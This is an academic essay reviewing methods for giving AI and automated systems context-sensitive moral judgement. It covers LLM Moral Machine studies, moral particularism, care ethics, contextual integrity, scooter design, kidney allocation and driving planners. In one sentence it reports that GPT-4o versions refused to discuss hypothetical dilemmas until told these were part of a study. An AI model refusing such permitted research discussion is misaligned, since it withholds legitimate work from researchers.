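Takemoto draws a stronger conclusion. He describes the result as a growth in "moral judgment capabilities" and suggests that larger models are more ethically reliable where safety is critical. A small distance can't support this, because two models can be equally far from human judgement and treat age very differently. The human AMCE for age was 0.49. A model that matched people on the other eight factors but ignored age, as the German rules require, would be at a distance of 0.49. So would a model that matched people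 on those eight factors but spared the younger group 99% of the time, because its AMCE for age would be 0.98.

The target has problems too. It includes the preference for people of higher status, which visitors mostly rejected when they could set their preference with a slider, so a model that refused to rank an executive above a homeless person would score worse. Takemoto values the Moral Machine because it records a range of opinions instead of one correct answer, but his measure compares each model with one worldwide average. A model that exactly reproduced one country's answers would still be some distance from the target, unless that country matched the average.

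In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is. They propose asking about "values" instead, because the word prompts people to ask whose values they are. Takemoto's study fits this description well, since it measures how closely language models agree with the average visitor to one website between 2016 and 2017. This could help predict how the public will react to a model's answers, or show when a new version has begun to favor pets over people. The nine separate figures would be more useful than the distance for detecting such a change.

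### Training a preference instead of copying one

A language model's preferences can also come from a theory. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o without using any survey of moral opinion as the target. They trained one to be self-interested and the other to balance its own interest against a principle borrowed from Kant, that one should act as one would want everybody to act.

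The researchers expressed the second preference as a formula:

Utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff, given what others will probably do + κ × own payoff, if others did the same

They set κ to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight. For each version they wrote 400 training examples based on a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Each example gave the payoffs, then the reasoning, then the best move according to the formula.

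Then they tested whether the training carried over to self-driving cars. They call this test the Moral Machine, but the questions come from the earlier surveys by Bonnefon and his colleagues, including the one about buying a car. Each version answered in 200 separate sessions. Both versions and the untrained GPT-4o always said that swerving to kill one passenger and save ten pedestrians was the moral choice. About three quarters of people in the original survey had said so.

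The answers about buying a car differed more. The figures show average willingness to buy on a scale up to 100. Lu and colleagues read the human figures for the life-saving car off a graph.

| | Life-saving car, with a co-worker | Life-saving car, with family | Protective car, with a co-worker | Protective car, with family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.5 | 27 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 71 | 66 | 21 | 14 |
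| Self-interested version | 87.5 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Moral version | 67 | 66 | 2 | 7 |

The moral version gave nearly the same answer whoever was in the car, as we would expect if it had learned to apply the same principle to everybody. But the untrained model was almost as consistent, so the training may have contributed little.

Lu and colleagues interpret the other version's drop from 87.5 to 20 as self-interest responding to higher stakes, which is doubtful. A self-interested buyer who worried about her family would want the car that protected them, and this version rated that car at zero every time. The average of 20 is also misleading, because the model gave opposite answers to the same question in different sessions rather than showing mild reluctance to buy the car. The standard deviation was 40.1, which on a scale from 0 to 100 is possible only if the model answered 0 in 160 sessions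 and 100 in the other 40.

GPT-4o's existing safety training makes all of these results harder to interpret. The models often refused to discuss the dilemmas until the researchers told them the scenarios were hypothetical and part of a study. The researchers also admit that the unanimous support for saving more lives may come from OpenAI's training rather than theirs.

The approach has one advantage over copying a survey, in that anyone can read the formula and dispute it. A carmaker that trained its software this way would have to choose a value for κ and explain the choice to the people on the road.

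## Why does context change what is right, and what must a method therefore do?

The formula with κ gives self-interest and principle the same weights in every case, and the model averaged from the Moral Machine's answers always gives youth the same weight. Many moral philosophers, including some who believe firmly in principles, think fixed weights are a mistake, but they disagree about how much the importance of a consideration can vary between cases, and why. VSD researchers haven't decided whether their method needs an ethical theory, so it would help to know what a method must do whichever of these philosophers is right.

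### Reasons that change direction

Moral particularism is the view that a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. We normally have a reason to do something if it would be considerate. It would be considerate to wipe the sweat from a torturer's brow while he works, but Dancy thinks this gives us no reason at all to wipe it, not even one that is outweighed by the victim's suffering.

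Dancy argues that reasons outside morality behave the same way. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you think you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same experience is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy sees no grounds for thinking that moral reasons work differently.

An average like the AMCE can hide such a reversal, because effects in opposite directions cancel out.

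The philosopher Brad Hooker (1999, in *Moral Particularism*) thinks the reversals come from describing reasons too briefly. He takes up Dancy's remark that the pleasure people get from watching a hanging makes the hanging worse, and suggests that sadistic pleasure might always count against an act and other pleasure always in favour. He similarly suggests that keeping a promise always counts in favour of an act, provided that nobody obtained the promise by coercion or deception and that it doesn't require anything immoral.

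Dancy replies that this mixes up two roles. If I promised to help you move house, my promise is the reason to turn up. The fact that nobody forced me to promise is what he calls an enabling condition, which has to hold for the promise to count but isn't a further reason to help.

A designer can leave most of this disagreement about what a reason is unresolved. Whether the absence of coercion is part of the reason to keep a promise or a condition for that reason, somebody has to find out if the promise was coerced. A form with a box for "promised" but nowhere to write "under threat" is inadequate on either view.

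### Duties that come from relationships

The ethics of care starts from the fact that people depend on one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* traces it to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings, who argued in the 1980s that traditional moral theories had a male bias. *Care and Justice in the Global Context* (Virginia Held, 2020) contrasts it with a morality of justice, which focuses on individual rights, equality and universal law. In Held's version, as Oxford University Press summarises it for students, we have responsibilities to the particular people who depend on us, and actual relationships can rightly take precedence over strict impartiality.

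Suppose a home-care agency uses software to plan its visits. Denise has washed and dressed Walter, who has dementia, every morning for three years. The software finds an equally qualified carer who lives nearer, and reassigns Walter to save twelve minutes of driving. Walter is frightened when a stranger undresses him. Denise also owes him something that the new carer doesn't, if only a proper goodbye, because he has come to rely on her. An observer who looked only at needs and qualifications would miss both his fear and her obligation, and so would see no loss in the change.

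One worry is that relationships can excuse favouritism. If Denise may put Walter first, perhaps the manager may give her own uncle the best carer. *The Ethics of Care*, a review of Held's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that Held seems to attack several overlapping ideas at once, including impartiality, impersonality and the priority of general rules. If we separate these ideas, the agency could be impartial by giving every client the same claim to a familiar carer, without being impersonal about which carer that is. Gilligan doesn't want care to be a matter of private loyalty either. According to Fundació Grífols' *The ethic of care*, she insists that its obligations should be universal.

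### Learning to see what matters

Neither a rule about promises nor a rule about familiar carers specifies when it applies. Aristotle thought people needed practical wisdom to judge this, which is the ability, acquired through experience, to see what matters in a situation and act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes him as arguably the forefather of particularism, because he held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part" and that judging particular cases depends on perception.

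Denise has some of this ability. One item on the agency's checklist is whether the client has eaten. Walter says yes, and a new carer would tick the box. Denise notices that the milk is unopened, remembers that he says yes to everything when he is tired, and makes him some toast. She could have followed a rule to check the milk, but nobody had written one, and the clue will be different next week.

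She may have learned what can matter in a case, rather than a longer list of rules. Dancy compares moral experience to knowing the word "and". Someone who knew only that it joins two statements would be confused when a parent finds a child downstairs at midnight and says, "And what do you think you are doing?" A competent speaker knows a range of uses of the word and can recognise new ones. Similarly, someone who has seen tact matter in one case knows to look for it in the next, without assuming that it must matter there.

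Experience can also teach people to see things that aren't there. The residents who wanted a camera to flag strangers probably felt sure they could tell who didn't belong. We can trust Denise more than them partly because she can point to the milk as evidence. If she said only that she had a feeling about Walter, she might still be right, but her manager couldn't tell her insight from a prejudice.

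### One diagnosis in two settings

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, has a more structured account of context, though it covers only privacy. She proposed the theory of contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) because older theories couldn't explain what was wrong with surveillance in public places. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on the norms of its setting, such as healthcare, education or friendship.

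In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the condition under which it flows (the "transmission principle"). Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she has depression, and a month later an interviewer asks her about it.

| Parameter | At the clinic | At the job interview |
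|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman | The woman |
| Recipient | Her doctor | A prospective employer |
| Type of information | A diagnosis of depression | A diagnosis of depression |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her treatment | In answer to a question she can't safely refuse |

The information is the same, and she gives it herself in both settings. A system that labelled the diagnosis "private" or "not private" would have to treat the two flows alike. The Open University's *Contextual Integrity and the Privacy-Transparency Tradeoff* describes a similar case, in which applicants expect to discuss their salary but would be alarmed by intimate questions about their health.

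Nissenbaum accepts that some new flows of information improve on the norms they break, so when a flow breaks one, she considers the interests of everyone affected, ethical and political values such as autonomy, and the purposes of the setting. Employers, for example, have an interest in hiring healthy people. But if patients feared that a diagnosis could reach an employer, some would lie to their doctors or avoid them, and other people's health could suffer too. The purposes of healthcare can also count against the patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

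Nissenbaum's parameters also explain part of what bothered people about the plaza camera. She argues that such cameras change the transmission principle, because people in a plaza can normally see who is looking at them, but people shown on a screen can't. This is her reply to those who defend the cameras by saying that anyone walking past could see the same thing.

Her theory starts with a presumption in favour of established norms because they usually represent a settled compromise. She admits that critics may find this naive, since some norms survive only because they suit the powerful. She hopes careful evaluation will expose such norms, but whether it does will depend on who carries it out.

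### Ross's duties and Hooker's harvest

The British philosopher W. D. Ross offered a way to keep principles without making them rigid. He thought we have several basic duties, and that each holds unless a more important one outweighs it. Hooker's version of the list includes duties not to harm people, steal, lie or break promises, and duties to help others, promote justice, show gratitude, make up for wrongs we have done, and give special weight to people we have special connections with.

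Ross didn't rank these duties, so it takes judgement to decide between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls him a generalist about which considerations count but a particularist about what we ought to do overall. In one of Hooker's examples, you can call an ambulance only by stealing somebody's change. You should steal it, but the fact that it is theft still counts against doing so. An outweighed duty can also require something of you afterwards. If an emergency forces you to break a promise, you were right to break it, but you still owe an apology.

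Dancy holds that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, and that its strength can vary too. For Ross, only the strength varies. The model averaged from the Moral Machine's answers fixed both direction and strength, so in its simple form it doesn't fit even Ross's theory, which gives general principles a larger role than Dancy's does.

Hooker defends principles by asking whom you would trust. In his example, Patty, a farmer, wants your help with her harvest this week and promises to help with yours next month. Each of you will go bankrupt without the other's help. You couldn't force her to keep her word by suing her or damaging her reputation, and all you know about her is that she is a sincere and committed particularist. When the time comes, she might decide that her promise counts for nothing, and any fact could change her mind.

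Gerry offers you the same deal, but he accepts duties like Ross's. He might break his promise to save the life or limb of a friend or relative. You can't be sure how great the danger would have to be, though clearly one chance in a million is too small and one in two is enough. But you know he will give the promise some weight, and you know roughly what could outweigh it. Hooker thinks you should make the deal with Gerry.

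The example is rather artificial, because we usually know more about people than their moral theory. Hooker says that some of his best friends call themselves particularists and that he would trust their promises. He also concedes that someone who never broke a promise would be the most trustworthy of all but would sometimes act wrongly. He concludes only that, if two theories are otherwise equally plausible, we should prefer the one that lets strangers trust each other.

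Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, reports Dancy's answer that we can generally rely on people to do what is right in the circumstances, just as we rely on them to act sensibly without first agreeing on principles of rationality. Dancy also denies that morality is a "social device" that people set up for a purpose, so he wouldn't judge a moral theory by how well it helps people cooperate.

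### When one system acts for millions

Dancy's answer is much weaker for a machine. We can often guess what other people will find reasonable because we grew up among people. Nobody knows software that way, and its good record is weaker evidence after an update has changed how it behaves. Whether or not morality is a device set up for a purpose, the agency's scheduling program is one, and part of its purpose is to let clients know who is coming and when.

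Scale makes predictability more valuable. An erratic carer makes a few clients suffer, and they can ask for somebody else. But if every agency in the country uses the same program, a client who can't predict it has no alternative. A car that shares the road with millions of people has to be predictable even to those who never chose to deal with it.

Equal treatment also becomes harder to check by ordinary means. When Denise gives one client longer than another, she knows both of them and can say why. Software may decide both cases without anyone comparing them. Dancy says everyone agrees that two cases deserve different verdicts only if they differ in some relevant way, but he leaves open whether a person must be able to say what the difference is. That may be a hard question for private judgement, but an agency that cut one neighbour's visits and not the other's should have to name the difference.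 Otherwise, neither the clients nor the agency can rule out that the program was responding to something like their postcode.

Particularism also raises a problem with accountability, because people who want to excuse themselves can nearly always find something special about their own case, and particularism seems to give them endless excuses. Dancy's remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at whether the case is really different. Chappell thinks most of us need firmer discipline, the kind we exercise when we say "I won't tell lies to my own husband -- end of story". Looking harder might be enough for Denise, who has a conscience and nothing to gain, but it isn't enough for a company that saves money every time its program finds a reason to shorten a visit.

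But scale also increases the harm a flawed rule does. Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 99% of cases. A carer who makes 2,000 visits a year will meet about twenty exceptions, and may start to question the rule if she is paying attention. Software that applies the rule a million times will get about 10,000 cases wrong. These mistakes will probably harm the same kind of person each time, because they all come from the same gap in the rule. The number of people affected is therefore a reason to want both stable rules and a way to notice when they don't fit.

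### Five requirements

No philosopher discussed here drew up a specification for AI systems, but their arguments support five requirements for any method that claims to take context seriously:

1. It must allow an open description of the situation, with room for facts that nobody listed in advance.
2. It must take account of relationships and history.
3. It must give the people affected a say in how others describe their case.
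4. It must provide for revision after the system is in use.
5. It must produce reasons and limits that other people can check.

The case for an open description doesn't depend on particularism. Hooker also needs to know about coercion and deception before he can say whether a promise counts. Even Nissenbaum's list of parameters may be incomplete. Her collaborator Anupam Datta urged her to add a sixth, how the recipient uses the information, and she has become increasingly convinced that he is right. If a theorist who has spent years on the subject can miss something that basic, so can a design team. A method can't record everything, but it should let people add relevant facts that don't fit its existing categories.

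Relationships and history also affect what is right. Care ethicists emphasise them, but Ross's duties of gratitude, promise-keeping and reparation also depend on what happened before. A system that received only information about the present couldn't tell a gift from the repayment of a debt.

The third requirement is that the people affected help describe the situation, because what people notice depends on their training and position. Denise's manager sees a twelve-minute saving, while Walter sees a stranger in his bedroom. Choosing between options that somebody else has described isn't enough, since the description may leave out what matters. Visitors to the Moral Machine could decide whether to hit a jaywalker, but she had no chance to tell them she was running from an attacker. People who can't speak for themselves, possibly including Walter, need someone who knows them to speak for them.

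A method must allow revision because nobody can foresee every case, and both sides in the philosophical argument make progress by considering new ones. Hooker refines his principle about promises when he meets a counterexample. Nissenbaum allows a new practice to replace an old norm if it better serves people and the purposes of the setting. A method that fixes its categories at launch cannot incorporate either kind of discovery.

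The last requirement comes mainly from Hooker and Chappell, and from the problems of scale. "Limits" are things the system may not do however good the reason seems at the time, such as going all day without sending anyone to a client who can't feed himself. Dancy could accept such a limit as a safeguard without accepting that it expresses a universal moral truth. Checking means that someone outside the company can find out what the system did and why, and compare that with what the company said it would do.

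### Where the requirements conflict

An open description makes a decision harder to check. If any fact can change the answer, the agency can always cite some fact to defend what its program did, and an inspector will struggle to show that it broke a rule. Diamantis makes a similar argument about privacy law in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025). He predicts that if courts adopted Nissenbaum's theory as a legal standard, even neutral judges would tend to favour companies, because a complex and uncertain test helps the side with more money and more experience in court.

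Part of Diamantis's concern is that Nissenbaum's method often involves comparing a new technology with something older. Scholars who used it compared search engines to public libraries, which normally keep readers' histories private. A search company's lawyers might instead compare a search engine to a shop whose owner remembers what customers like. Diamantis doesn't claim that any other theory of privacy would do better, and a simple rule can also favour companies. In the United States, for example, the law has largely let companies do what they like with personal data as long as they mention it in terms of service that few people read. His prediction is about courts, but a client who disputes a decision by the care agency would face much the same imbalance.

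The agency could reduce the conflict by letting any relevant fact justify giving a client more than the standard visit, but allowing only a short published list of reasons for giving less. This protects clients from clever excuses for giving them less, but it doesn't make the decisions fair, because carers' time is limited and an exception for one client may mean a later breakfast for another.

Here, attention to relationships also conflicts with equal treatment. If Denise stays with Walter, a new client who lives nearby may get a different carer every day. A general right to a familiar carer would help only if the agency had enough staff to honour it. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much Denise and Walter's three years together should count against the needs of a client who has no regular carer yet.

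Learning about relationships can also violate privacy. To know that Walter trusts Denise, and that he stopped speaking to his son after a quarrel, the agency must collect information that he may have meant only for her. By Nissenbaum's standard, a detail that Walter can properly share with his carer may not belong in a database that managers and software suppliers can read. A method could therefore meet the first two requirements by violating contextual integrity. Letting Denise make some decisions herself would avoid recording the quarrel, but her reasons would then be harder for others to check.

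Giving people a say in the description helps those who describe themselves well. A client with a persistent daughter will probably have a fuller file than one with no family. Once people learn which details earn a longer visit, they may also exaggerate, as voters could in the averaging system. Asking for evidence discourages this, but it burdens those least able to provide it. An advocate for clients without families would be a better remedy but would cost more.

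Revision conflicts with predictability, since a client who has arranged her day around a nine o'clock visit loses something when the agency improves the rota. The agency may be right to make the change, but on Ross's view an outweighed duty still leaves obligations behind, so it owes her notice, an explanation and perhaps some help adjusting. Changes to a safety limit need more caution than changes to a timetable, because a mistake could permanently harm the people relying on the limit.

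How to balance the requirements depends on how much time there is and whether a mistake can be fixed. The agency can usually hear an objection and correct the rota the following week. Half a second before a car hits a pedestrian, there is no time to find out why she is in the road. Engineers therefore have to do most of the work on the car's behaviour earlier, when they choose its speed on that street and can still ask residents why they cross where they do.

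## Do methods that take in more context work?

Several research groups have tried to bring more context into design, moral surveys and driving software. Their methods have been good at finding things that simpler methods missed. Most of the studies stop before there is a product to test, so it is harder to say whether these methods lead to better products.

### Scooters on the footpath

The people on either side of the screen in the plaza study never had to get past each other, but riders of hired e-scooters do meet the people they inconvenience. In *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services*, Kegalle, Salim and colleagues (2026) adapted VSD for services like scooter hire, which depend on where people are and affect others who share the same streets or buildings. They advise designers to map the places a service affects, find out who else uses them, and interview people about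 encounters there and about local rules and habits. Designers should then consider whether to support a value in the software, in the physical surroundings, or in both.

The researchers tried this on shared e-scooters in Melbourne. They used academic papers, news stories, policy documents and accident reports to make a long list of people and organisations the scooters might affect, including pedestrians, cyclists, drivers, councils and local businesses. They then used three months of trip records to decide whom to prioritise. Most trips began and ended within 10 metres of a footpath or, less often, a cycle lane, and few began or ended near shops, offices or public transport stops. The researchers therefore prioritised pedestrians and cyclists, along with the councils that regulated the scooters.

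This is a sensible use of local data, but the records contained only the start and end of each trip, not the route. Parked scooters would be expected to stand near footpaths anyway. Counting encounters also doesn't measure harm. A wheelchair user forced into the road by a fallen scooter once a month may have more at stake than a hundred people who step around one every day. VSD's usual rule of thumb would place her near the top of the list, which trip data alone would not do.

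The interviews were more revealing. Kegalle and colleagues spoke to six riders, six pedestrians, six cyclists, four council representatives and an employee of a scooter company. They asked people to describe their last encounter with someone on a scooter, including where it happened and how both of them reacted. Cyclists complained that they signal their turns by hand and scooter riders don't. But a scooter becomes unstable when the rider lets go with one hand, so this apparent rudeness was partly a fault in the vehicle. A survey asking people to rate the importance of safety would probably have missed this. The researchers suggest fitting scooters with turn indicators.

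Another of their suggestions shows how hard it is to act on such details. Some inexperienced riders used the footpath because they felt safer there. Kegalle and colleagues propose software that detects when a scooter is on a footpath and nudges the rider back to where scooters are allowed. That would protect pedestrians but put the most nervous riders among bicycles and cars. The researchers also recommend separate lanes, which would be better for everyone, but a scooter company can't build them.

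The pedestrians interviewed for the study were all 34 or younger, so it left out elderly pedestrians, who have more to fear from being knocked over.

Nobody has built or tested the proposals, and the city banned hired scooters in 2024. Kegalle and colleagues think the ban supports their advice to combine software with physical changes. They point out that the app showed parking zones on a map but didn't direct riders to them, and footpaths filled up with badly parked scooters. They may be right, but the company's employee told them that its trial of designated parking had 98% compliance, which is hard to reconcile with a ban that followed complaints about parking. The trial may have covered only a few places, or the company may have counted generously.

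A team would also have to repeat much of this work in every city. Few Melbourne trips began or ended near businesses, but another study linked scooter demand in Louisville, Kentucky, to nearby restaurants, bars and shops, so local businesses would presumably deserve more attention there.

### Choosing a moral tradition

Even with better interviews, a team still can't tell which wishes deserve to count. The residents who wanted a camera to flag strangers could have described their hallway in detail without making their request any fairer. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (Conwill, Levis and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by starting from virtue ethics, the study of the qualities people need to live well. Designers choose a tradition, work out what its virtues would mean for a particular technology, and look for existing designs that encourage them.

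The researchers tried this with social media and Catholic Social Teaching, the part of Catholic doctrine about human dignity and the common good. One of its principles gives priority to the poor and vulnerable. Accepting this principle would give a team a reason to side with the visitors over the residents, which the interviews alone couldn't do.

Conwill and colleagues examined X, TikTok, BeReal, Gmail and Discord and described seven design patterns, or reusable solutions to common design problems. They then asked 24 technology researchers and professionals in the United States whether each pattern would be good for social media if companies adopted it widely.

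| Pattern | What it recommends | Good overall | Ambivalent | Bad overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification Intentionality | Send only essential notifications | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear Algorithmic Comprehension | Explain recommendations and let users change them | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Moderated Mingling | Let large groups set and enforce their own rules | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Moderated Entry | Check that people joining large groups are genuine | 14 | 6 | 4 |
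| Chats Over Feeds | Prefer conversations to endless streams of posts | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Friends Over Followers | Keep personal sharing to mutual contacts | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| No Lurking | Hide other people's posts until the user posts something | 6 | 5 | 13 |

No Lurking and Moderated Entry were among the less popular patterns. No Lurking was supposed to encourage participation, but 19 participants worried that people would learn less, and many pointed out that newcomers read quietly to pick up a group's customs. Moderated Entry's identity check can keep out spam bots, but half the participants worried about losing privacy or anonymity, which may protect a whistleblower or someone who faces discrimination. The same check could make one group safer and another more dangerous. Conwill and colleagues, whose method began with general virtues, conclude that each pattern needs an entry for "context",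 or a fuller note of its drawbacks, to explain which kinds of technology it suits.

The researchers withheld the existing notes on drawbacks from the participants to avoid influencing them. Designers with the full patterns might judge them more favourably, or at least use them more carefully.

Conwill and colleagues also claim that the patterns mostly express the intended virtues, but the evidence for this is weaker. They counted how many participants mentioned each benefit or concern, matched each one to the Catholic principles it seemed to support or violate, and subtracted the violations from the support. But they matched no concerns to two of the six principles, care for creation and subsidiarity (making decisions at the lowest suitable level). No pattern could therefore score below zero on either, whatever the participants thought.

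Eighteen of the 24 participants were Catholic and three were Protestant. The researchers report that the Muslim, agnostic and atheist participants answered much like the others, but three people are too few to show much about how people outside Christianity would receive the patterns. One of the two non-religious participants liked the principle about family and community but would put less emphasis on blood and legal ties. A tradition gives designers a reason to overrule some preferences, but people outside the tradition may ask why they should accept that reason.

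The largest obstacle may be money. Five of the eight participants with relevant industry experience doubted that big technology companies would adopt the patterns, because many of the patterns would reduce the time people spend on an app. Conwill and colleagues don't expect those companies to change and hope instead for smaller, community-run services, which could at least show whether people who say they want fewer notifications are happier with fewer.

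### What a list of weights leaves out

The Moral Machine's successors could ask richer questions without any change in how products are designed. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants imagined they were on a hospital committee, chose between two patients at a time, and explained their reasons. They could take back their answers.

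Each patient had six features: the years of life a transplant would probably add, the number of dependants, obesity, likely working hours after the operation, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. Researchers have often represented such choices with a linear model, which scores each option by adding up its weighted features. The Moral Machine's voting model also worked this way.

One participant cared only whether a patient had any dependants, because losing a parent would cause enormous suffering whether the family had one child or two. This person thought only the first dependant should add points, and so rejected adding a fixed number for each one, which would give a patient with two children twice as many points as a patient with one. Half of the participants used a threshold like this or adjusted a feature in a similar way.

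Others let one feature affect how much another mattered. Two participants thought child dependants mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave more weight to time on the waiting list when the two patients were close in other respects. This last view is especially hard to build into a scoring system, because the importance of a patient's wait depends on who the other patient is.

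The same fact could also matter for different reasons. Some participants cared about past drinking because it might predict whether the patient would look after a new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for becoming ill. If the patient had been sober for ten years, the first reason would nearly disappear and the second might remain. A model with one weight for "used to drink heavily" can't distinguish these two groups until its data include such a patient.

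Engineers could fix some of this with a better formula. They could replace the number of dependants with a yes-or-no feature, or add a term that combines dependants with age. But different people need different formulas, and every addition requires more evidence. Six features make 15 possible pairs. The 23 features in the Moral Machine's voting model make 253, but each visitor answered only about 14 questions.

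A more serious difficulty is that people change their minds. Four of the 20 participants revised an opinion during the interview. One first said working hours shouldn't matter, then began to treat them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the operation. Six were unsure of some judgements, and some said more information might change them. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), also on kidney allocation, found that models trained on people's answers from different sessions made significantly different predictions.

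Some of this instability may just be carelessness, in which case averaging over several sessions would help. But if someone has changed her mind for a good reason, averaging would mix her current view with one she has given up. An interviewer can ask her why her answers changed, but a website that records only clicks can't.

This evidence has limits. Two of the three comparisons in the interviews came from earlier research in which many people had changed their answers, so those comparisons were harder than average. Participants also sometimes confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Keswani and colleagues compared people's explanations with the assumptions behind existing models, which doesn't show how often a simple model would choose the wrong patient. Simple models of the Pittsburgh food charity's voters predicted roughly 90% of choices.

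Keswani and colleagues think that matching people's choices isn't enough, because people will trust a system more if it also reaches its decisions in a way they recognise. That seems right when somebody will ask for an explanation. For example, a patient who was ranked second wouldn't learn much from hearing that the formula usually agrees with the public.

The patients in this study were also only lists of features. One participant doubted that having dependants shows a patient will take care of the kidney. A real patient could have answered that doubt, but nobody in the exercise could speak for the patients.

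### Should a machine adapt to its user's morals?

Keswani's participants changed their minds by thinking, but people's judgements also shift with who they are with, their role at work or their mood. Some researchers want machines to follow these shifts. Van Berkel, Tag and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an AI system should look for the option that best fits its user's moral convictions in the current situation, within limits set beforehand.

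Van Berkel and colleagues tested whether a story could shift people's morals. The abstract lists 82 participants, but the results describe 62, of whom 59 remained after an attention check. One group read Aesop's fable of the lion and the mouse, another read the wolf and the lamb, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire about how much morality mattered to them, scored from 20 to 120. The averages were 98.4, 95.9 and 99.7, and the researchers found no proof that the stories had any effect.

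This is weak evidence that context makes no difference. The groups had about 20 people each, the fables were mild, and a person can change her view of a particular case while still caring about morality just as much.

The researchers also asked directly whether context affects people's moral values. Twenty-nine participants thought it did and 26 thought it didn't. One felt their values were refined in class, but threw them "out the window" with friends. Another found it easier after a glass or two of wine to make a decision that would otherwise feel wrong. A third thought values should stay fixed, although people might express them differently in different places.

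The wine is a problem for the proposal because it changes what the drinker is willing to do without changing what he ought to do. A phone that adapted to its owner's convictions while he was drunk might help him send a cruel message that he would regret the next morning, and the message would hurt the recipient just as much as if he had been sober. When Marta let herself into Tom's flat, the context that mattered was the burst pipe, the key and the quarrel, not her mood.

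Van Berkel and colleagues say openly that they study what people believe to be right, not what is right. Some of their examples also avoid the problem. They suggest that a television service might avoid recommending shows with nudity when guests are in the room. The guests' presence is a good reason to adapt, because they will see the screen too. A system needs to notice changes in who is affected and how, and these may be unrelated to any change in its user's standards.

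Participants disagreed about who should set the standards. Suggestions included the user's own past behaviour, a panel of experts, teachers and nurses, and a national referendum. One participant wanted a local decision by people who share a space every day, including workers, housewives, homeless people and the young. Such a decision would at least include some of the people who are affected by a system but never use it.

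### Dividing the risk on the road

An automated car has no time to consult anyone, but its software can consider the risk to everyone nearby. Recent planning software tries to minimise risk, which *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes as potential harm to the automated car itself. The paper proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) aims to distribute risk fairly among them.

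A simplified example shows why the choice of perspective matters. Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist while another car approaches. As before, each risk is the chance of a collision multiplied by its severity, and the numbers are invented.

| Path (invented figures) | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Risk to oncoming driver | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
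| Middle | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Far from the cyclist | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

A planner that protects only its own passenger passes close to the cyclist. One that minimises the total takes the middle path. One that protects whoever is worst off stays as far from the cyclist as it can, even though this increases the total. The 2022 paper cites *A Theory of Justice*, in which the philosopher John Rawls argued for giving priority to the worst-off members of society.

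Engineers can combine two of these aims in a cost function, and have the car take the path with the lowest cost:

Cost = a × total risk + b × highest individual risk

If a and b are both 1, the close path has a penalty of 16, and the middle and far paths have 12 each. Any extra weight on either aim breaks the tie and decides how much room every cyclist gets. As with κ in the formula for training language models, someone has to choose a and b and defend the choice.

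Simulations can show whether a planner divides risk as its formula specifies, but not that the division is fair. *Considering Perspectives* describes an earlier algorithm that minimises risk according to four ethical principles. Its developers argue that this makes the distribution of risk fair. The paper also acknowledges that driving ethics is difficult to define objectively and therefore difficult to measure. If a developer defines fairness as keeping the highest risk low, a planner built to lower that risk will score well by design.

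A planner of this kind handles changing speeds, distances and probabilities much better than the Moral Machine's scenarios did. But it doesn't account for the fact that the cyclist gains nothing from the passenger's journey, or that people cross here because the nearest crossing is ten minutes away. Engineers could allow for some of this by interviewing people who use particular streets, much as Kegalle and colleagues interviewed people about scooters, and then choosing different weights or speeds for those streets. The planner could then apply the findings in half a second.

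### The methods against the five requirements

The table gives a rough judgement of each approach. It treats the kidney interviews as a way of finding out what people think, because Keswani and colleagues didn't propose to allocate kidneys by interview.

| Approach | Open description | Relationships and history | A say for those affected | Revision in use | Reasons and limits others can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
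| VSD for shared places | Yes, through interviews | Partly, through past encounters | Partly, with no older pedestrians | Recommended but untried | Gives reasons, but few firm limits |
| Virtue-based patterns | Partly, through notes on drawbacks | Yes, for example friends and strangers | Little, since technologists judged the patterns | The authors invite criticism of the patterns | Written reasons, with many exceptions |
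| Kidney interviews | Yes, for the person deciding | Partly, through dependants and past conduct | No, the patients were invented | People could revise their answers | Gives reasons, but sets no limits |
| Adapting to the user's morals | Partly, through data about the user | Mainly the user's own | The user only | Continuous | Limits set in advance, but unspecified |
| Planners that share risk | No, only risks that the car can estimate | No | Only if engineers consult people about the weights | Possible, by changing the weights | Yes, if the company publishes the formula |

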